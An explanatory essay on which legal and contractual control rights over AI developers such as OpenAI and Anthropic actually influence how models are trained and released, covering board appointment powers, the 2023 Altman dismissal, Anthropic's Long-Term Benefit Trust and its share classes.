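# Which control rights over an AI developer reach the model's behavior

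## What a control right is and where a model's behavior is decided

A few companies, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build the most capable AI models. These developers depend on investors for money and on cloud companies for computing power. Large customers set terms for what they buy, and governments can restrict what developers sell. Many of these parties hold control rights over the developer. A control right is a legal or contractual power to decide, veto, inspect or withhold something the developer needs. Examples include a vote on the board and a contract clause that lets a cloud company suspend service.

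A right over an AI developer *reaches* the model when exercising the right, or credibly threatening to, changes a decision about how the developer trains the model or offers it to others. Many rights over a company concern mergers, dividends or accounts, and may never reach the model. A right that exists on paper but has no known case of changing such a decision is a nominal right.

Leverage is bargaining power that comes from what a party could withhold, whether or not it has a right to decide anything. A customer that provides a fifth of a developer's revenue has leverage because it can decline to renew, even if its contract gives it no say over the product. An investor with a contractual veto over a merger has a control right but usually very little leverage over the model.

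### Authority on paper and in practice

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their example of an ordinary corporation, shareholders have limited control over the directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives often rubber-stamp projects that the company's divisions send them.

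The cause, in their account, is information. Their model has a principal (a board, say) with the right to choose a project, and an agent (a manager) who investigates the options. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks the project she prefers. An uninformed principal does best to accept the agent's proposal, since a choice of her own might turn out much worse. Her expected payoff is

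EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is her profit from the project she likes best, α measures how far the agent's favorite project also serves her, and g(E) is what it costs her to become informed. The middle term is the part where the agent has real authority. To put invented numbers on it: if a board understands one proposal in five well enough to judge it, and the staff understand nine in ten, the staff's choice goes through on their word in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of cases. The board has kept its right to decide throughout.

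Aghion and Tirole list conditions that widen the gap between formal and real authority, including a superior with too much to supervise and a decision that is urgent. Both are common at AI developers, where the technical questions are hard and release schedules are short. The chain of authority runs from shareholders to a board (Anthropic's has seven directors), then to executives, and finally to the researchers who pick the training examples. Shareholders have the least information, and their formal authority is narrow. According to Aghion and Tirole, it usually covers changes to the charter, mergers, directors' conflicts of interest and the election of directors, none of which is a decision about training.

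### What contracts leave open

No contract covers every situation, so *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties write down, and residual rights, which cover everything the contract leaves open. It defines owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it. For example, a publisher might order a fixed number of copies from a printer under a contract that doesn't provide for a second print run. If the book sells well, whoever owns the press decides whether to print more. If the printer owns it, he can refuse, which lets him negotiate a larger share of the profit for agreeing.

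Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce ownership to the power to exclude other people from an asset. In their example, a chef on a luxury yacht can learn a new cuisine at a cost of 100, and the skill will be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on board. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to split the gain with both the skipper and the tycoon, so he expects 80 and does not learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef expects to split the gain only with the tycoon. He expects 120 and learns. The chef's decision depends on who could later exclude him from the yacht, even if nobody ever does.

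Hart and Moore also observe that an owner can dismiss particular workers, while a customer can "fire" only the whole firm, by no longer dealing with it. A company that dislikes how a model answers can switch to another developer, but it cannot replace the team that trained the model. They add that a claim on profits can be separated from a right of control, so a large financial stake need not carry any power to decide.

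An AI developer's most important asset is its model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run or retrain the model. No investment agreement or purchasing contract can list everything a model might say, so most questions about its behavior are residual. The owner of the weights, usually the developer, decides them unless a contract or law provides otherwise.

### From training data to withdrawal

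Several groups inside the developer decide a model's behavior at different times. The earliest choice is what data to train on. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, notes that this data may alter a model's outputs and that the choice of architecture can matter too. Research and engineering staff usually make these choices, long before outsiders see the model.

Post-training follows the first large training run and shapes a model's manner, values and refusals. Researchers do this work too. Anthropic's team page, *Alignment*, describes staff who develop the methods, environments and datasets for training Claude, and who work on the persona it should have. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude also uses Anthropic's written account of its intended character to construct synthetic training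 data.

That written account is a model specification, a developer's statement of how its model should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the document as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, with which all other guidance and training should be consistent. Its primary author, the philosopher Amanda Askell, also leads the team that shapes Claude's character (Valentine, *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, 2026). Much of the relevant knowledge therefore sits with the people who draft the document, which is where Aghion and Tirole would look for real authority. OpenAI spreads the work more widely. Anyone at the company can propose a change to its Model Spec, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from research, product, policy, legal and other functions approves the final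 version (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). At both companies, trained behavior can depart from the text.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The developer's product staff usually write it for the company's own applications, and business customers write their own when they build on the model. Changing it requires no training and can take effect the same day. The developer's rules limit what a system prompt can change. OpenAI has hard rules that neither customers nor users can override, and defaults that they can. It has also publicly committed never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

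Safeguards are the filters, monitoring and access limits around a model. Safety staff typically design them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations among the tools the company uses after launch. According to a job listing reported by SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI's head of preparedness determines when a model needs further safeguards or restrictions, and that work informs release decisions.

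The release decision determines whether, when, to whom and with which safeguards the developer offers a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the technical reports and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership has formal authority to approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun to revise these rules. OpenAI's latest account, *Managing frontier AI risk* of November 2026, treats use by the company's own staff as a separate stage between research and public release, with its own tests and monitoring.

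After release, the developer can still retrain a model, rewrite its system prompt, tighten its filters or withdraw it. One reason OpenAI lists for updating the risk report it keeps under European rules is further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities. The teams that set up the model usually make the routine changes, while executives normally decide whether to withdraw it.

### Behavior and availability

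Decisions about data, post-training, the specification and the system prompt affect what the model does, while decisions about release and withdrawal affect whether the developer offers it and to whom. Safeguards can do either. A filter that blocks an answer changes the behavior a user sees, and an access limit determines who can use the model.

In a case it published in July 2026, OpenAI first changed access to a model and then changed the model's behavior. During limited internal use of the model, which was built for long tasks, staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. The pause left the model unchanged. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model's behavior changed only afterwards, when the company built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and added monitoring of whole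 sequences of actions.

A right over availability is mostly a power to block release. Its holder can keep a model off the market but cannot write its training data. The right affects behavior indirectly, when the developer would rather change the model or its safeguards than lose the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, shows release depending on safeguards within one company. OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and its own rules then required stronger safeguards before release. An outside party with a veto could similarly withhold approval to press the developer for changes.

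### One refusal, seven places to change it

Suppose a model refuses a lawful request to help write a business plan for a tobacco company, and someone wants the refusals to stop. OpenAI's Model Spec uses this request as an example, where the desired response is a structured plan and demanding ethical justification is a violation. At a developer whose model does refuse, the change could come at any of these points.

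| Point | What someone would do | How lasting the change would be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Add material in which advisers help lawful but unpopular businesses, then train a new model | For the life of that model, though later post-training can reverse the effect |
| Post-training | Train the existing model on full answers to such requests | Lasts in that version and every copy of it; the next version may need the same training again |
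| Specification | Write that lawful businesses get ordinary help | Until someone amends the text; the model stays the same until training follows |
| System prompt | Instruct the model to help with such plans | In one product, until someone deletes the line |
| Safeguards | Switch off a filter that blocks the topic | Until someone switches it on again; useless if the refusal comes from the weights |
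| Release decision | Offer selected customers a separate version that answers | As long as the developer offers that version; the general model still refuses |
| Later change or withdrawal | Replace the refusing model with a retrained one | Lasts for users of the developer's own service; outside copies of the old weights still refuse |

A business customer can try to change a refusal through the system prompt without asking anyone, and this will work if the refusal is a default. If the refusal is a hard rule, the customer has to persuade the developer, which may prefer to make a separate version rather than change its main model. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company already has some specialized models that do not fully fit it.

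Post-training is the most direct of the lasting changes, but its effects are hard to confine. Askell and colleagues write that training Claude on even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on the model's understanding of itself. They worry, for instance, that a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation could teach a model to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Training away one refusal might likewise unintentionally weaken others. A new sentence in the specification carries less of that risk but takes longer to work. OpenAI usually aims to write its Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models currently do, so a party that wins a change in wording may have to wait for the model's behavior to change.

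### Four questions for every right

Whether a control right reaches the model comes down to four questions.

1. Which decision could the right touch?
2. Has the holder used the right, or credibly threatened to?
3. Did the decision change?
4. Would the developer have done the same anyway?

A charter or contract will often answer the first, and news reports and company announcements can sometimes answer the next two. The fourth is much harder to answer. If an investor with a board seat complains about the tobacco refusals and the next version of the model no longer refuses, the complaint may have caused the change. But the developer may also have had its own reason to cut refusals, especially if it believes, as Anthropic's constitution does, that excessive caution is a risk just as real as harmfulness. The public record would look the same in either case. It typically gives the date and content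 of a change but not the deliberation, since board minutes and commercial contracts are mostly private. The people involved also have reasons to shade their accounts, because a developer would rather say it acted on principle than under pressure, and an investor may enjoy the credit.

When a change follows a right-holder's complaint, the evidence that the complaint caused it is stronger if the developer had announced the opposite plan or returned to that plan once the pressure ended. Comparing the developer with similar ones that faced no such right-holder also helps, and litigation occasionally makes internal messages public.

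A right that nobody has used may still deter. In Hart and Moore's account, workers act partly in the owner's interest because the owner could exclude them later. Similarly, developers who expect a veto can drop a plan before they submit it, which leaves no veto on record. Aghion and Tirole distinguish superiors who build a reputation for overruling subordinates only in important matters from those who rubber-stamp decisions because they know too little to object. Both produce a long run of approvals that looks the same from outside. Calling a right "nominal" therefore describes its known record and does not prove that it is powerless. Anyone who claims that an unused right deters should be able to point to evidence, such as a plan that the developer cut back before it went to the holder, or testimony from someone who was there.

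## Board seats and the power to appoint directors

A corporation's directors choose its chief executive and oversee that person's work. At most companies the stockholders elect the directors, and only stockholders can remove or sue them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each moved much of the power to elect directors to a body with a public purpose. At OpenAI it is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. At Anthropic it is a group of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anyone who says that such a body controls the model is relying on an argument like this:

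1. The body picks the directors, or most of them.
2. Directors can replace the chief executive.
3. The chief executive decides how to train the model and when to release it.
4. So the body controls the model.

A body that appoints directors controls the board's decisions only if the directors act as it wishes, and they have no general legal duty to do so. Both companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The directors decide how to strike that balance. The appointing body can replace a director whose judgment it dislikes, but often only after the vote it wanted to change.

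### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors tried to replace their chief executive. A nonprofit's board then governed all of OpenAI, including the subsidiary that sold the models, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

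On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. The directors appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. On Sunday they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

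Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. On Sunday night its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. On Monday OpenAI employees sent the directors an open letter, threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

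Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Altman got his job back at once but regained his board seat only in March 2024.

No court overturned the directors' vote. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. So directors can replace a chief executive, but this replacement lasted less than five days. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes the reversal to the employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors.

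### Why the staff could win

OpenAI's employees had no right to choose a chief executive, but they had leverage because they could all leave. That threat is ordinarily weak when people need a particular company's computers and models to do their work. In Hart and Moore's yacht example, the chef similarly depends on whoever can keep him off the boat. But Microsoft had computing power and a license to much of OpenAI's technology, and it had publicly offered to hire the employees. The directors could still exclude people from OpenAI, but those people would now lose much less.

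The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a mass departure or a badly weakened company would have endangered the sale. The letter therefore shows that nearly everyone wanted Altman back, but not how many wanted it for the sake of the work.

This kind of authority depends on employees acting together, because a company can go on training models after a handful of researchers leave but probably not after nine in ten employees do. In 2024 several of OpenAI's prominent safety researchers resigned, some with public criticism, and no comparable reversal followed.

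The crisis had no known effect on how OpenAI trained a model. OpenAI also continued to release features, opening ChatGPT's voice feature to all free users on the Tuesday, while the chief executive's post was still in dispute. Aghion and Tirole's account of real authority would predict this, since the people who knew how to ship the feature were all still at work.

### What the directors were worried about

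WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown in trust between him and the board. It ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances as causes. The motive matters because a dismissal over safety would at least have been an attempt to influence the model's behavior. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

A Harvard Law paper that Fortune (2026) reported on argues instead that the directors' attempt to remove Altman set safety back. According to the paper, the directors thought he could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, but he is still there, while the directors who cared about safety and leading researchers with similar concerns have left. The departures are real, but the paper's conclusion also depends on what would have happened if the board had done nothing, which nobody can observe.

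The two readings are closer than they look, because a board that cannot rely on what its chief executive tells it cannot supervise safety or anything else. For example, Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. OpenAI had called the launch a research preview, and few people there expected it to matter much. Still, the directors had full formal authority over the company and learned of the most consequential release in its history only after it happened.

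### Microsoft's observer seat

From November 2023, following the crisis, a Microsoft observer could attend OpenAI's board meetings and receive confidential information, but could not vote on anything, including the choice of directors. The obvious benefit was early information, since the dismissal had caught Microsoft unawares. An observer can also speak, and directors may listen carefully because Microsoft supplies OpenAI's computing power, but any such influence would come from Microsoft's leverage as a supplier.

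Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, writing to OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and that the role was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in Europe, Britain and the United States were then examining the partnership, and a seat in the boardroom made it harder for Microsoft to show that it did not control OpenAI. Microsoft did not give that as its reason. Press reports had said Apple was about to take a similar seat, but it did not, and OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its partners instead.

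Microsoft's observer seat was a nominal control right over the model. No known decision about training or release changed because of the observer, either during the eight months Microsoft held the seat or when the arrangement ended.

### The OpenAI Foundation and the company's board

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the equity, but its control does not depend on that stake. Under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, as Stokel-Walker reports, the Foundation keeps the authority to appoint and remove every director of the company. (The memorandum also gives a safety committee of the Foundation the power to halt a release, which is a separate right.)

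On paper this is as strong as an appointment right can be, but it is weaker in practice because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A body made up largely of the people it supervises has little reason to dismiss them. Suppose the company's board approves a launch that one Foundation director thinks reckless. To remove the people responsible, that director would have to persuade colleagues who approved the launch as members of the company's board.

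Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she worries about directors who serve on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She adds that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI is governed, since it has to publish so little.

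Although OpenAI's two boards overlap, at least two of the Foundation's directors have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. His position is stronger than that of Microsoft's observer because he can vote on the Foundation's board, which can dismiss the company's directors.

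The Harvard Law paper's author doubts that the new structure changed much. He told Fortune that OpenAI's directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023." This seems right about their formal powers, since they could still dismiss a chief executive. But they would face the same constraint that defeated the last attempt, because staff can still leave and demand for AI researchers has not fallen. The Foundation is not publicly known to have removed a company director over a model.

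### How Anthropic's trust elects directors

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Stockholders elect the other three in a general vote, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of that vote.

The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created in 2023 and only the trust holds. Anthropic designed this power to grow with time and with the money the company raised, so that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the right to elect four directors to February 2026. That September, the company merged the trust's 1,000 shares into one. The share has no economic rights and, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), no expiry date. It lets the trust elect and remove its own group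 of directors and generally carries no other stockholder vote, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public.

Trustees must have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewal. Zinner reports that they must give the board's nominating committee advance notice. In January 2026 Anthropic described the choice as made "in consultation with Anthropic." The company thus learns of a candidate and can comment before the choice is final, but neither arrangement gives it a veto.

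In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Only Shah remained from the original five, who had also included Christiano, the researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

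The trust has no vote on a training run or a launch, but it has a right to early warning of some decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), draws on the charter in force before the share sale. It lists two events that Anthropic must tell the trust about in advance, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. According to loops, the purpose is probably to let the trust stop such a step through its directors. If Anthropic planned to hand a capable model's weights to another company, for instance, the trustees could urge their four directors to vote no. If a director refused, the trustees could try to install someone else before the deal closed. Replacing a director takes time, however, and the directors might still decide to approve the deal.

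This may explain why accounts of the trust's strength disagree. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic said in its registration statement, published four days later, that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trust can block decisions only through the directors it elects. Such a power works much better against a merger or a sale of weights, which need a board vote, than against a change in post-training, which usually does not.

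### How employees can contest a choice

*Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report relaying an account by the news site TechCrunch, describes a limit on the trust's control over one of its four board seats. When the trust appoints a director to this "designated" seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval. If it does, Anthropic's employees vote on the decision.

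The committee is not independent of the founders. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a fully independent nominating committee, according to a Reuters article carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is its president, a co-founder and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

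A single seat can decide which side has the majority. Suppose the trust wants to slow the company down, but the designated director sides with the three directors elected by the general vote. If the trust tries to remove this director, the committee objects, and the employees back the committee, then the founders' side has four votes on the seven-member board and the trust's remaining directors have three. This fits one of Mowshowitz's main conclusions in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees cannot overrule it alone because the committee has to object first, and the committee's objection fails without the employees' support.

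Anthropic employees other than the founders vote through another special class of stock, Class E, which has no economic value and carries votes on only a few matters. A month before the filing, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) described a plan for employee stock that would break ties on some corporate issues. Anyone who goes to work for a competitor loses the stock, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

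TechCrunch compares this with the OpenAI crisis and suggests, partly correctly, that Anthropic has written the power of employees into its structure. The formal vote gives staff a say over one seat while they stay, but their leverage over everything else still comes from being able to leave. OpenAI's staff forced the directors to give in by threatening to join another company, and an Anthropic employee who left for another company would lose this vote.

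During the OpenAI crisis, investors and clients asked Anthropic's lawyer Brian Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told all of them it could not, TIME reported. Anthropic's trust differs from OpenAI's old board because its members choose directors but do not hire or fire the chief executive. But the charter does not require researchers to keep working for a chief executive they do not want. If four directors dismissed Dario Amodei and most of the staff objected, those directors would be in about the same position as OpenAI's were on the Monday after they fired Sam Altman.

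### Changing or ending the trust

In 2023, Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Under the charter that loops examined, however, turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several classes of stock. Loops inferred that the failsafe provisions must be in the trust agreement, a separate contract that was secret at the time.

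The required supermajority was meant to rise as the trust's power grew. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's outside lawyers, gives two reasons for this: experience would accumulate, and commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful. According to 凤凰网, once the founders' special share is gone, the trust continues until 85 percent of ordinary stockholders vote to end it, or until the trust itself decides to withdraw and the board approves. Holders of slightly more than 15 percent of the votes could therefore block a stockholder vote to end the trust.

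An 85 percent threshold makes it hard for the many thousands of stockholders in a listed company to disable the trust over something they dislike, though critics had long suspected that investors could do so easily. The contest over the designated seat is the more likely threat to the trust's influence. It needs no supermajority of stockholders and leaves the trust formally intact. Reuters reports that if the Class T share disappeared or passed to someone with other aims, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public purpose, but trustees would no longer be choosing a majority of them with that purpose in mind.

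### From the chief executive to the model

A body that fully controlled the choice of chief executive would still have only indirect control over the model. Its control over releases would be more direct. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on a release. Anthropic's arrangements are less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for executives to defer to the board on such a decision.

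The right to appoint directors affects training only indirectly, through the chief executive, who mostly influences researchers' work through budgets, deadlines and the choice of team leaders. A new chief executive could change a model's character this way, but it would take months and rely mainly on the same staff who built the old model. The appointment right is therefore poorly suited to changing how a model handles, say, medical questions, and better suited to changing how much risk a company accepts.

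Anthropic seems to have intended this. In its 2023 account, it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It said the trust could, for example, make sure the company's leaders have an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of prioritizing being first to market above everything else. The safety policy Anthropic adopted that year also required board approval for changes to the policy, after consultation with the trust. Because the policy governed when a model was safe to release, consultation brought the trustees closer to release decisions than their power over board seats did.

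According to press reports, trustees encouraged Anthropic to limit the rollout of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company first offered only to selected users. If so, the trust's influence extended to a model's release. This is plausible because trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those that involve AI's risks (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), and a model that can break into computer systems is the sort of thing they would discuss.

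For now, the account suggests that Anthropic listens to its trustees, but it is weak evidence that their right to appoint directors reached the model. The trustees reportedly gave encouragement, which any respected adviser could give. Nothing on the public record shows that they threatened to replace a director, or that Anthropic dropped a plan for a wider release after hearing from them. The company also had its own reasons for caution, and OpenAI, which has no such trust, likewise applied stronger safeguards before releasing its Astra model. Anthropic and the trustees also both benefit from a story in which the trust works. An account of executives who wanted a general release but gave way to the trustees would be much stronger evidence.

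### Doubts about the trust

The most practical complaint is that the trust has not fully used its power to elect directors. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left six directors, three of them elected by the trust: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three were the two Amodeis and the investor Yasmin Razavi. For those months the trust had elected only half the board, though it had the right to elect a majority. Under the charter in force before the share sale, according to loops, the chief executive could normally break a tie. Dario Amodei would therefore usually have had the deciding vote in a three-to-three split.

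The five-month vacancy was a risk, even though it did not take away any of the trust's rights. The trust exists for rare emergencies and cannot know in advance when one will come, and five months is a long time at an AI company. However, trustees who choose slowly may choose better, and the three directors the trust had elected were well placed. Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings was the lead independent director.

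The second complaint was secrecy, which Anthropic has partly addressed. For three years outsiders had to judge the trust without seeing the agreement that governs it. On October 7, 2026, loops urged the company to publish the agreement, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who governs increasingly capable models. Rijo records that Anthropic filed it nineteen days later as an exhibit to its registration statement. Stock market rules probably had more to do with the filing than the criticism did, and loops had expected it. The agreement sets out the trustees' powers, but it cannot show what they ask the company, what advice they give or whether anyone follows that advice. Outsiders would need to know this to judge whether the trustees' powers are a deterrent or a formality.

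Frazier thinks the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise questions about independence. He calls giving five people such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Turnover since 2023 partly eases the concern about independence, because trustees, not founders, elected nearly everyone now serving. But in August 2026 one trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but a trustee who might one day want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and the rule against financial stakes does not cover that.

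Mowshowitz raises a different problem when he calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The current trustees are distinguished in global health, national security, economics and physics, but none is known mainly for AI safety work, as Christiano was. Shah and Fontaine also run other organizations. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such a group would usually leave real authority over a hard technical question with the staff. The trustees could hire their own advisers or pick directors who know the subject well. The seat that Kreps left would have been a natural one for such a director.

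## Voting shares and investment without votes

The vote for directors is the most important power that shares carry, unless a body such as Anthropic's trust picks the directors. Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, also gives stockholders a vote on mergers, sales of substantially all of the company's assets, dissolution and charter changes. It leaves running the business to the directors, so stockholders cannot vote to stop a training run or change what a model refuses.

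Stockholders could try to write such a rule into the company's charter or bylaws, but Delaware law makes this hard. The directors must approve a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it. Stockholders can usually pass bylaws without the directors, but Delaware's Supreme Court wrote in 2008 that bylaws should define the process by which a board makes decisions, not dictate particular business decisions.

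Some shares carry more votes than others. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has all the common types. Its Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B "super-voting" shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares, so they control just over half the votes with a much smaller part of the equity.

### Anthropic's shares after the listing

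Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed with 1.127 billion Class A shares sold at $83 each. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public buyers, the founders and others | General matters, one vote per share, together 49.9% | Yes |
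| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | General matters, 50.1% | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

Anthropic's two largest outside investors, Amazon and Google, hold only Class N stock, which has no ordinary vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. If either company sells shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A stock, so they gain votes only after Amazon or Google no longer owns them.

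Public buyers do have votes, but these cannot outweigh the founders' single Class F share. If the stockholders have 1,000 votes in all, the founders' share has 501 and the Class A shares together have 499. Companies normally fill each board seat separately, and stockholders can cast all their votes for each seat. Even if every Class A holder backs rival candidates for the three seats that the trust doesn't fill, the founders' candidates win all three by 501 to 499.

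Cumulative voting, which some companies use, would change this by letting stockholders pool their votes for all three seats on one candidate. The Class A holders could then give a single candidate 1,497 votes. The founders would have 1,503 to divide, far too few to put three candidates above 1,497, so the Class A holders would be sure of one seat. Anthropic warned buyers that they generally cannot affect the election of directors "regardless of how they vote," which would be untrue under cumulative voting.

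Outsiders hold less than 49.9 percent because each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. The founders' majority doesn't depend on those shares. Lichtenberg calculates that the founders could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep their say over the controlling vote, which new stock cannot dilute.

The members of the founders' company decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes. Any four of the seven members can therefore control a general stockholder vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

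Public votes could matter if most of the founders cannot agree, because the Class F votes then follow the split among Class A votes. If 60 percent of the Class A votes favored an outside candidate, that candidate would also receive 60 percent of the founders' 501 votes and win with about 600 of the 1,000. The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. While the founders are united, though, public buyers can vote on three directors, mergers and charter changes but cannot decide any of them.

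### What investors negotiate besides shares

In 1997 Microsoft bought $150 million of nonvoting stock in Apple, a deal that Lichtenberg compares with Amazon's and Google's stakes. The shares gave Microsoft no say over Apple's products, but in a contract that was part of the same settlement, Apple agreed to make Microsoft's Internet Explorer the default browser on Macintosh computers.

Investors in AI developers negotiate such contracts too. A consent right lets an investor veto decisions listed in the contract, such as a merger or the issue of new shares. A consultation right only requires the company to hear the investor's opinion first, which it can then ignore. These contracts are usually secret, so the best public evidence about them comes from competition authorities that can demand documents.

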